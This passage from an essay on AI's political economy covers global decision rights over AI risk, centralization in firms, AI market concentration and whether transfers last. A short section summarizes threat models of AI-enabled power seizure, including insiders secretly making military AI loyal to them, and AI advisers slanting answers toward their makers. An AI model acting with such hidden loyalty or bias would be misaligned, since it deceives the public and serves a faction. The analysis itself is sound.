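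Jones also notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble on a much higher standard of living. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 16.7% to double their consumption, compared with 7.7% for an average American and 3.7% for someone who consumes twice the average. Rich countries that banned a risky technology might therefore deprive poor people of a gamble they would have taken, which is Coase's reciprocal problem again. But the poor would want the gamble only if they expected to share in the gains.

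In Jones's model, everyone consumes the same amount, and a single planner decides after weighing everyone's well-being. In reality, a particular group has to decide.

### The all-affected principle

Sweden built a nuclear power plant at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometers of the plant, so the Danes would probably have suffered most from a serious accident. But Swedish voters, through their parliament, decided where to build the plant, how to maintain it and when to close it. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses this case to show that a decision can be democratic within one country and still leave out many of the people it endangers. A parliament that licensed a dangerous AI system could likewise endanger people in the rest of the world who had no say in the decision.

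The *all-affected principle*, which goes back to the Roman law maxim "what touches all must be approved by all", would have given the Danes a say. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But Dahl also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

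The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this kind of conclusion. Fung and Gray summarize Goodin's 2007 position as giving everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin explains why electorates have usually followed borders. People who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on a wider range of matters, so they have good reason to make rules together. Goodin argues that distance is no longer a convenient way to tell who has such dealings, and that foreigners with similarly close dealings should have a vote for the same reasons as neighbors.

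Other versions of the principle give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose the AI project carries a 10% risk of death, and well-being again follows the logarithm. The owner expects to gain 1.47 units of well-being, and a person whose consumption stays the same expects to lose 0.6. The owner would have about two and a half times as much influence as one such person, but 99 such people together would have 40 times as much as the owner. Those 99 people might have nothing to offer if they had to bargain instead.

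### Only those subject to the rules

The main rival is the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people who have to obey the rules in question. It fits the familiar idea that governments need the consent of those they govern. It also seems to keep electorates close to their present size. For example, Danes mostly don't have to obey Swedish law, so they would have no vote on Barsebäck.

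The principle may include more people than its supporters intend. Swedish law requires people in cars to wear seat belts. Arrhenius points out that anyone in the world who went to Sweden and broke this law could be prosecuted, so in a sense it binds everyone. Goodin adds that many states claim the right to punish foreigners for acts abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism.

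The all-subjected principle leaves out people who are harmed by decisions that do not bind them. A law that allowed companies to release dangerous AI models would not require anything of a farmer in Malawi, but those models could kill her. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that the principle is still mainly concerned with making states democratic, while many important effects now cross borders. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle might work best as part of the all-affected principle, since being subject to a law is one way of being affected by it.

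### Is the principle circular, unbounded or unworkable?

David Miller, another political philosopher, thinks the all-affected principle is circular. Suppose a country can choose between two AI policies. Under the first, its people would gain 10 and foreigners would lose 10. Under the second, its people would gain 5 and foreigners would neither gain nor lose. Foreigners seem to be affected only if the country chooses the first policy, so we would have to know the result of the vote before we knew who could take part in it. Miller argues that the only sure way to avoid this problem is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean the whole human race.

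Arrhenius replies that a decision affects people if they would be better off under one available option than under another. The foreigners have 10 at stake whichever policy wins. People who would fare equally well under both policies have nothing at stake, so the principle doesn't have to include everyone. If the effects are uncertain, people could have influence in proportion to the probability that the decision affects them.

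This answers the charge of circularity, but it gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the options. If a company considered only two ways of releasing a model, and both would harm foreigners equally, foreigners would have no say because the choice would make no difference to them. Yet a third option might have spared them. Arrhenius counts control over the agenda as a form of influence, so people may also need a say in which options reach a vote.

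*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* takes a less favorable view. It argues that Goodin's broad version is the only coherent one but cannot be used to draw boundaries between electorates. It also points out that the principle would also exclude people, because a citizen whom a decision didn't affect would lose the right to vote on it.

A second circularity concerns who decides which people are affected. Frederick Whelan objected in 1983 that if this is settled by a vote, somebody must first decide who may vote, and so on forever. Arrhenius answers that the question calls for evidence and a theory of people's interests, and that a vote couldn't make the answer true. But experts also disagree about whom AI will harm. In practice, a court or commission would have to decide, which would give it considerable power.

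Whelan also argued that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that this is impossible and treats the principle as a standard for comparing institutions. Warren adds that people can have a say without a vote, for example through public hearings, lawsuits or organizations that speak for them. Some institutions already roughly follow the principle. Parents can join the association at their child's school, while people across town usually can't.

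Robert Nozick challenges the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In his best-known example, four men propose to a woman. Her answer affects all of them, but they should not get to vote on it. Supporters of the principle agree. Arrhenius would give her a veto because her interest in choosing whom to marry is so important, although the men may still try to persuade her. An AI company could claim a similar right to make its own decisions, but its claim to privacy is much weaker than hers if those decisions expose millions of people to a risk of death.

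*Defining the demos* (Saunders, 2012) suggests limiting what a group may do to outsiders, instead of letting them take part in its decisions. Individuals may run their own lives but may not injure others, and a country could face similar limits. This would protect people who can't vote, including infants and animals, without a global election. Somebody would still have to set the limits, and a ban on imposing any risk on outsiders would ground every plane that flies over a border.

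### Guardians for people who cannot vote

Future people can't vote today. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent future people, children and animals. A proxy might have votes in parliament, a veto, the right to delay a decision or only the right to give advice. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their work but can't overrule them.

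If every future person had one vote, the proxies casting those votes might outvote everyone alive. Future people also could not correct or dismiss their proxies, so a proxy could mistake its own opinions for the interests of future generations.

Even a sincere guardian might not know what to recommend. Suppose that AI would bring infinite consumption, and that γ is 2. When Jones gives more weight to the future, the highest extinction risk worth taking falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Two guardians who cared equally about future generations could therefore give opposite advice because they disagreed about whether AI would reduce the death rate that much. The second result also treats extinction like any other cause of death, though Jones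 notes that many people would consider extinction worse than the same individual risk of death in a population that survives.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to give them representation. A common argument for this kind of view is that a major decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so that after a few generations entirely different people are alive. Someone who lives in a badly damaged world would not have existed without the decision that damaged it, so it is hard to say that the decision made them worse off. But many philosophers think it can still be wrong to leave behind a miserable world, even if doing so harms no particular person. They can support a guardian for future people without claiming that those people have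 a right to vote.

Animals clearly have interests, since they can suffer, but people disagree about how much weight those interests should have. It is uncertain whether AI systems have interests at all. Giving them votes would also create a practical problem, because a company could copy a system a million times overnight and use the copies' votes to win elections.

### Sharing the benefits across borders

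The worker in Manila is alive and could vote, but may care more about replacing her income. The simplest proposal is a global basic income. Growiec and colleagues report that even a national basic income would probably need international coordination to keep owners from moving their capital abroad. A global one would also be very expensive. Nayebi's basic income for American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, which would provide only about $380 per person if divided among everyone in the world.

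Another proposal, by M. B. Garman, would help countries that use AI but don't own the companies. Large companies would contribute part of their value to a public fund that gives everyone equal shares. The contribution could depend on how much a company sells in the country, so the company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. But a country too poor to buy much AI would receive little.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by Larsen and co-authors, in which countries agree to limit the total production of computing power and robots. Companies would buy permits within this limit, and the revenue would fund a citizens' dividend. Governments that negotiated the limit would help decide how fast the technology spread. But if each state kept the money from its own permits, countries without an AI industry would collect very little.

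| Proposal | What people abroad would get | Who would keep most of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Money, if profits are very high and the company includes them | The company |
| Global basic income | Money | The governments that fund it |
| Contributions based on local sales | Money, through shares in a national fund | The companies |
| Limits on computing power and robots | Money, if countries share it, and a vote for governments on the limit | Companies, within the limit |
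| Basic allocation of computing power | Access | The supplier |
| Publicly funded AI agents | Access, and help with bargaining | Whoever holds the rights and the money |
| Open global investment | Money and perhaps votes, for those who can buy shares | Holders of the shares with the most votes |
| International body | A vote for governments | The member governments |

Money could replace the worker's lost wages, and access to AI might help her find other work or get medical advice, but neither would let her refuse a risk to her life. To refuse it, she would need a vote, a representative or a legal limit that someone could enforce against the company.

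Warren suggests creating international bodies for decisions that affect many countries but that no existing institution is responsible for, and sees the Paris climate agreement as a step in that direction. Such a body would probably give votes to governments, so the worker would depend on her own government to represent her, and people under a dictatorship might gain no influence. The members would also have to agree on how to count votes. With one vote per country, Tuvalu would have as much influence as India. If votes were allocated in proportion to population, the United States would have about 4% of them and could refuse to join.

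## Whether advanced AI concentrates decisions

The worker in Manila might have less need for a vote if her call center's manager still decided how to run it. Advanced AI could move such decisions to a distant headquarters, or it could give small businesses and individuals abilities that only a headquarters used to have. Economists disagree about which effect will be larger. Their disagreement goes back to an argument in the 1930s and 1940s about socialism and what a central planner could know.

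### Hayek and the person on the spot

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that no board could get the information. Millions of people each hold a little of it, and much of it concerns what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change daily. Officials who compile them into statistics have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

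Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and learns it from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

Hayek's argument applies to companies as well as governments. He described competition as planning by many separate people, and monopoly as falling between competition and central planning. But his argument is about efficiency, so it would give no reason to let anyone else decide if a central authority could gather all the knowledge and use it well.

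### A headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can gather local knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Either the headquarters or the managers own the cafés' assets, such as the ovens. No contract can cover every contingency, such as a new rival across the street, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

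The three parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts effort into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the earnings by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager who could earn something alone gets a larger share. Owning the ovens therefore gives a manager a reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes, since the manager could still earn money from that knowledge if talks with headquarters broke down.

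The outcome depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which the return on effort increases when the headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1.5, the return is 50% higher. Local autonomy α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the return on effort that a manager could get without the headquarters.

Let *V* be the return on a little more effort when one manager and the headquarters run a single café. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's reward for that effort is

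λ*V*/6 if the headquarters owns both cafés, and

*V*/6 + α*V*/2 if each manager owns one.

The sixths and the half come from the Shapley value. The first reward is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get only a tenth of the return alone, central ownership is more efficient once coordination makes effort 30% more productive. If the manager could get half, coordination has to make effort two and a half times as productive. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If the headquarters' contribution matters enough, central ownership can be more efficient at a lower λ.

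This result does not account for Hayek's problem. Suppose each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has and cannot pass on. If a headquarters owns both cafés but has an agreement with only one manager, it can run only that manager's café and gains nothing from owning the other. Central ownership no longer strengthens anyone's incentives, and it takes away what a manager could earn alone. Total earnings are therefore higher if the managers own the cafés.

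Once the knowledge can move, the headquarters can buy it along with the ovens, and λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Companies began moving it long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, call in staff and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level", said Debbi Fields, its co-founder. That software followed explicit rules. AI also learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that people cannot put into words, and a company can then copy those skills to a thousand sites. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes such know-how as codified for machines but not for humans.

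### How much a headquarters can handle

A headquarters may have all the information and still be unable to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* similar sites, of which the headquarters can handle *K*. Central ownership is more efficient if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten sites and α at 0.1, the second factor is 1.12, and the threshold depends mostly on capacity.

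| Sites the headquarters can handle | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 5.61 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.24 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.12 |

If the headquarters can handle only two of the ten sites, the coordination gains at those two have to make up for weaker incentives at all ten. If AI lets it handle every site, a coordination gain of just over 12% is enough.

The model covers only two extremes, in which the headquarters owns everything or nothing. A real chain could buy the two sites it can handle and leave the other eight independent, so centralization might proceed site by site as AI improves, well before the chain could run them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ or α for any actual business. The model therefore explains why AI would push towards centralization, but it can't be used to predict how far centralization would go.

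A more efficient arrangement is not necessarily fair. The following amounts are invented but fit the model with α = 0.1 and λ = 1.5, and they exclude the cost of everyone's effort.

| Earnings | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| One manager alone | 6 | 0 |
| Headquarters alone | 0 | 30 |
| Headquarters and one manager | 60 | 90 |
| All three together | 120 | 150 |
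| Each manager's share of the total | 33 | 30 |
| Headquarters' share of the total | 54 | 90 |

Central ownership raises the total by a quarter but leaves both managers with less. In the model, they would agree to it only if the headquarters paid them at least 3 each for their ovens and knowledge. A real headquarters might instead record how its managers work, train an AI system on the recordings and pay nothing extra. The model also leaves out waiters, customers and neighbors, so its efficiency result doesn't count whatever they would lose by dealing with a manager who can no longer decide anything.

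### What the concentration figures show

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization in American data. They report that the share of an industry's sales going to its four largest firms (the *four-firm concentration ratio*) rose in retail from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and by 5 to 8 percentage points across private industries since the late 1990s. They also cite research finding that firms that spend more on information technology grow larger, more in sales than in staff.

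The 40% figure for retail is probably an average of the top four companies' shares in narrow kinds of retailing, rather than four companies' share of all retail sales. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measures concentration in a whole sector this way. Four chains may dominate hardware stores, for example, while four others dominate pharmacies. Retail sales came to $7,041 billion in 2022, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Retail Sales Reach $7,040 Billion*, so four companies with 40% of the total would have sold about $700 billion each, more than Walmart sold worldwide.

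According to the Federal Reserve's *A note on industry concentration measurement* (2023), the average concentration ratio rose by 18.9 points in retail between 1997 and 2017, but by only 1.5 points in manufacturing, and it fell by 5.4 points in health care. These figures don't support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claim that manufacturing was among the sectors with particularly large increases. More recently, the rise seems to have stalled. *Still Insignificant* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes breaking up companies because of their size, puts the average across 889 industries at 34.3% in 2017 and 34.6% in 2022. In web search and related information services, however, the ratio rose by more than 35 points in those five years.

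The trend is also much older than computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, find that American business has become more concentrated in large companies over the past century. Citing their work, Chicago Booth Review reports that the top 1% of companies held 70% of corporate assets in the 1930s and hold 90% now. Each improvement in communication may have helped headquarters control more, as the model would predict, but economies of scale could also have produced the trend.

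Sales figures are an indirect measure of who decides, since a large chain can let its store managers choose their own stock. Still, *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* attributes the national increase in concentration to people in different places buying more and more from the same firms. A town may have as many stores as before, but people at Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, now choose what some of them sell.

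All of this happened before transformative AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict its effects. A better test would be whether companies that adopt AI take decisions away from their local managers, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave that question to later research.

### Goldfarb's reply

In the published comment *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could also flow the other way. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the know-how that is hard to write down, about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with advanced AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain.

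In the model, AI would then raise α. If a manager could get 80% of the return alone instead of 10%, λ would have to exceed 3.4 instead of 1.3. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but expect centralization to prevail wherever sites depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will raise α or λ more, and no one has measured either effect.

Goldfarb adds that platforms can provide coordination without taking over every decision. Millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify for payments and logistics and still run their own businesses day to day, though Amazon sets the fees and decides how to rank sellers in its search results. Goldfarb also expects access to AI to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and mobile phones, if several AI companies keep competing. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were already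 using generative AI.

Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of one-person billion-dollar companies. Goldfarb thinks such companies could be a form of radical decentralization, because individuals could compete with large corporations. But within each company, one person would make all the decisions, including those that thousands of employees might once have influenced. An economy of such companies could have many more owners but far fewer people with any say at work.

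Whether AI strengthens ordinary people may depend on what it can do without them. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it solves problems for them without competing for their jobs. AI that can also do the work itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, although the economy produces more. Goldfarb's restaurant owner is in a strong position as long as the AI needs an owner to work with. If it could run the restaurant alone, the chain could use it too, and the owner's only remaining advantages would be the lease, the savings and the customers' loyalty.

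Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other forces that favor local decisions. AI systems learn less about rare situations because there is little data on them. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own, and in battle even a delay of milliseconds can matter. Machines, like people, cannot foresee everything, so local AI agents may need authority to deal with surprises. Local judgment is also more valuable in turbulent times, which fits Hayek's view that economic problems arise only from change. Since the arrival of transformative AI would itself be turbulent, this suggests that centralization might come late.

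They expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. Their remaining examples depend on what people want. The law can block mergers or require a licensed human to approve a treatment, and people may insist on a human judge even if a machine would be more consistent. Better technology won't remove these limits by itself, but voters or legislators might, especially if the limits become expensive.

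### The dispute over natural monopoly

Goldfarb's optimism depends on competition among AI companies. Some economists fear that AI is, or will become, a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and then $50 a year for each customer who uses it. One company with 100 million customers has costs of $150 per customer in the first year. If two companies split the customers equally and each trains its own model, each has costs of $250 per customer. A company with more customers than its rival can therefore charge less and take the rival's customers.

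Korinek and Vipra identify economies of scale and scope that may push the AI market towards concentration. A popular model also collects more data from its users, which helps the company improve it and attract more users. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their work, warns that the market could "tip" towards one or a few firms. But it also notes that AI has weaker network effects than social media. People join a social network because their friends are on it, while a chatbot can be just as useful to someone whose friends all use another.

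Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*. A company that starts from one avoids the $10 billion training cost and pays only to run the model, so being large no longer brings much of an advantage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that such models are turning AI into a commodity, because each extra dollar spent on training buys less of a lead over them. But someone still has to pay to train the open models, and may stop releasing them.

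Recent evidence suggests that the market for the models themselves is competitive. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer a model that no rival beats on both quality and price, up from two about three years earlier, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026) also find frequent turnover among the leaders, and calculate that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability.

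Yet most customers do not choose the cheap models. Open models consistently accounted for less than 30% of the text that models processed, according to the 2025 version of that paper, quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model. Much of their data comes from OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so other customers may be even less likely to switch.

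Customers may stay with one AI supplier partly because they learn how to get the most out of its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that this experience can keep a business with its first supplier even if that supplier opens its AI model enough to help a rival. Suppliers have more trouble keeping customers who can take their experience with them when they switch.

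The market for chips and computing power is much more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing. The five largest American technology firms were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers. By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that AI markets are highly competitive and that fears about them are overstated.

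The evidence so far suggests that AI models are not a natural monopoly, but it does not rule out lasting dominance by the companies that supply model developers. For example, a café owner could choose among 47 developers that all rent computers from the same three companies.

### Wealth and shares of AI labor

Even if AI companies compete fiercely, people who are already rich may end up controlling most of the AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives, and that each household then receives a permanent share of the AI labor according to its wealth on that day. If household *i* has wealth *kᵢ*, its share is

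*kᵢ*^θ / (the sum of *k*^θ over all households),

where θ measures how much wealth matters. Suppose 99 households own 1 each and one household owns 100.

| θ | Rich household's share of AI labor | Each other household's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.01% |

When θ is 1, AI labor is as concentrated as wealth already was. Maresca thinks θ could well be higher, because the wealthiest have more market power and are better placed to use AI.

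People who expect this have a strong reason to save before AI arrives, since anyone who is 1% richer when it arrives gets about θ% more AI labor from then on. But if everybody saves more, nobody's share changes and everybody has consumed less. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Lenders also want compensation for giving up capital that would have earned them a larger share. Maresca calculates that if θ is 1, one-year interest rates would rise to 10–16%, depending on how soon people expect AI, compared with about 3% if wealth did not affect the shares.

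These numbers come from an extreme model. Households save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is unrealistic. The amount of AI labor is fixed, whereas in a real economy people could build more data centers and latecomers could buy in. The model shows how people would behave if they believed that wealth would determine control. It doesn't predict growing inequality, because all households start out equally rich. It also treats income from AI labor and control over that labor as one thing, although a household that held only nonvoting shares would get the income without the control.

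### From automation to political power

The economic arguments concern who runs cafés and data centers, but a small group could also use AI to take over decisions that bind everyone. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes several ways this might happen.

These arguments all start from the fact that large undertakings have needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is acceptable, or at least keep them from quitting. A leader with a workforce of AI systems would need far less consent. As labor lost its bargaining power, everyone else would also have less to withhold.

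Advanced AI could concentrate decisions by making it easier to seize power. People who control military AI might take over a government without winning over any soldiers. They could be officials whose orders the systems follow even when those orders are illegal, insiders who have secretly made the systems loyal to them, or hackers who gain control from outside.

Economic growth could also concentrate decisions. No country now earns more than about a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year thanks to AI while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would have just over half of world output after five years and 99% after about 25. By then it could ignore most international institutions. If a handful of people controlled that country, they might make the most important decisions for the whole world.

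People would have good reason to resist either development but might not understand what was happening in time. Companies may keep their progress secret, events may move too fast, and the AI systems that people ask for advice may give answers that favor the companies that built them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a similar concern about companies whose AI searches and summarizes the news. 80,000 Hours worries most about combinations, since a group that controls information can more easily become rich, and many political scientists would add that money buys political influence.

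Skeptics can question each step, and 80,000 Hours sets out many of their objections. AI may never become capable enough, or using AI to improve AI may bring only modest gains, so that no developer gets far ahead. The growth example depends on a lead lasting decades, while the OECD finds that the best combinations of quality and price are overtaken within months. This is the skeptics' best evidence, but it covers only models on sale. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some unreleased models internally, and a company that had automated its own research might have little reason to sell the results.

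Voters, courts, the press and rival elites have power now and will try to keep it. Most powerful people would lose if one small group took control. Anyone planning to seize power with AI would have to trust the AI not to turn on them. These obstacles are serious, but less so if the change comes quickly or people mistake it for an ordinary race against a foreign rival.

Some concentration might make the world safer, because a single developer would feel less pressure to neglect safety and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Goldfarb warns that spreading AI widely could make cyberattacks and advanced weapons easier to obtain. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international coordination can also reduce these dangers, and that concentrating power might raise the stakes of competition and make powerful people more willing to take risks.

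Efforts to prevent concentration may also just move power from one group to another. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to take control but may make it easier for officials to do so. Where capabilities are too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests giving several independent bodies, such as the legislature and outside auditors, access to them so that neither the company nor the executive branch has sole access.

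## Whether payments last when the recipients have little power

If a few people end up making the decisions about AI, everyone else may live on payments that those few could stop. Some past and present cases offer partial evidence of what might happen next. European elites had to decide whether to share power with workers, oil monarchies pay citizens who cannot vote them out, and democracies support millions of people who do no paid work. But the rulers in all these cases needed many human workers and soldiers, so none comes close to full automation.

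### Revolts abroad and votes at home

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory says that elites extend the vote when they fear a revolution. There is no yearly record of how much nineteenth-century rulers feared one, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, use revolutions in other countries as an indirect measure of that fear. In March 1848, for instance, the king of Denmark could follow the revolutions spreading across central Europe almost day by day, and he promised reform before one reached Copenhagen.

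Aidt and Jensen list 42 events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 in which rival armed blocs with wide popular support each controlled important parts of a state for at least a month. Their main estimates use the 16 largest. The threat to country *i* in a given year is

*T*ᵢ = the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*R*ⱼ over all other countries *j*,

where *R*ⱼ is the number of events in country *j* and *w*ᵢⱼ is a weight. One version counts all events equally, and others give more weight to countries that are closer or speak a related language. Aidt and Jensen then look at how the share of men with the vote changed in 12 Western European countries.

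One more event abroad went with a rise of almost two percentage points. They put the long-run effect at about 30 points, but that assumes the threat stays higher by one event every year. In their model, the effect of a single event fades by about half in ten years as other countries catch up. They also find that one more event raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75%, which would take a 5% chance of reform to about 8%.

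As the theory predicts, more distant events had smaller effects. In one version, an event added 3.38 points minus 0.0019 for every kilometer between the two capitals, so a revolution 500 kilometers away added 2.4 points and one 1,500 kilometers away added 0.5.

Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen allow for this by comparing countries within the same two-year period and by counting each country's liberal writers, and the result holds. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole result. But they can't rule out that reformers within the elite used foreign revolutions as an argument for something they already wanted.

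Among countries with data on inequality, the more unequal ones responded less to revolutions abroad, presumably because their elites had more to lose from democracy. That would be a bad sign if AI led to an economy in which almost all income goes to owners. War was also associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote. This fits the idea that governments reward people they need as soldiers, although war did not help explain when reforms happened.

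The study is much weaker evidence about payments. Aidt and Jensen's theoretical model leaves out transfers, and when they add the share of the budget spent on health, education, housing and welfare to their estimates, its effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ova cites the study to support the claim that elites redistribute only as far as the threat of revolt requires, but the study tests whether such threats led to wider voting rights.

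The vote was not always permanent either. France restricted it in practice under the Second Empire, and Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal lost their democracies between the world wars.

### What new voters did with the vote

Wider voting rights did not always bring more redistribution. In *Democracy Comes to Europe* (2006), Toke Aidt, Jayasri Dutta and Elena Loukoianova studied 12 Western European countries between 1830 and 1938. They found that government spending grew as countries dropped property and income requirements for voting, but that most of the increase went to infrastructure and internal security.

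Some new voters wanted lower spending. *The Retrenchment Hypothesis* (Aidt, Daunton and Dutta, 2010) compared towns in England and Wales in 1868, 1871 and 1886. Spending on local amenities fell at first as the electorate grew, and rose only where the electorate grew further, probably because the first new voters were small property owners who had to pay the local taxes.

The clearest effect on transfers comes from the United States, where many states had used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep poor people from voting. Thomas Husted and Lawrence Kenny (1997) studied state spending from 1950 to 1988 and found that when these rules ended, turnout rose, especially among the poor. Welfare spending also rose, but other spending did not. Courts and Congress removed these barriers during the civil rights era, when much else was changing in the same states, so voting may not explain the whole increase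 in welfare spending.

Together these studies suggest that voters support transfers when they expect to receive more than they pay. If AI left most people with little income to tax, a majority would expect to gain from large transfers and would have strong reason to vote for them. That would give owners a motive to want fewer people voting.

### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" takes its name from countries whose governments get their money from oil and need little from their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after allowing for income, religion and earlier level of democracy. Ross estimated that oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered a country's score by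 about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy.

Ross found some support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may quiet demands for a say. Oil also pays for police and soldiers. And growth based on oil does not move people into the industrial and service jobs in which they might organize.

Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in ways that statistics miss. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from long before the oil booms of the 1970s. Venezuela, for example, was a dictatorship before it found oil and became a democracy while it was a major oil exporter. Haber and Menaldo found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, greater reliance on these resources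 was associated with slightly more democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo using their own data. They found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries just as prices soared, and the money began to go to the rulers. Choosing a turning point after seeing the data makes it easier to find an effect, but the nationalizations are a good independent reason to look for a change around that time.

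If Andersen and Ross are right, the political damage depends on who collects the income. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI. A government that taxed them heavily or took them over to pay its citizens would come to resemble an oil state. If it left the profits alone, it would still need its citizens' taxes for a time, but the companies' owners would gain the money and influence instead.

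### The Gulf and Norway

The Gulf monarchies are the best evidence that rulers may pay people who have little power over them. For decades, citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have received free health care and schooling, cheap electricity, help with housing and well-paid government jobs, and they pay no tax on their wages. Foreigners, whose employers can send them home, do most of the work in private companies, so in this respect Gulf citizens already resemble people whose work has been taken over by machines.

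Gulf monarchies have raised payments when unrest threatened them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Bahrain's king gave each family 1,000 dinars in February, and in March Saudi troops arrived to support the government while it crushed the protests.

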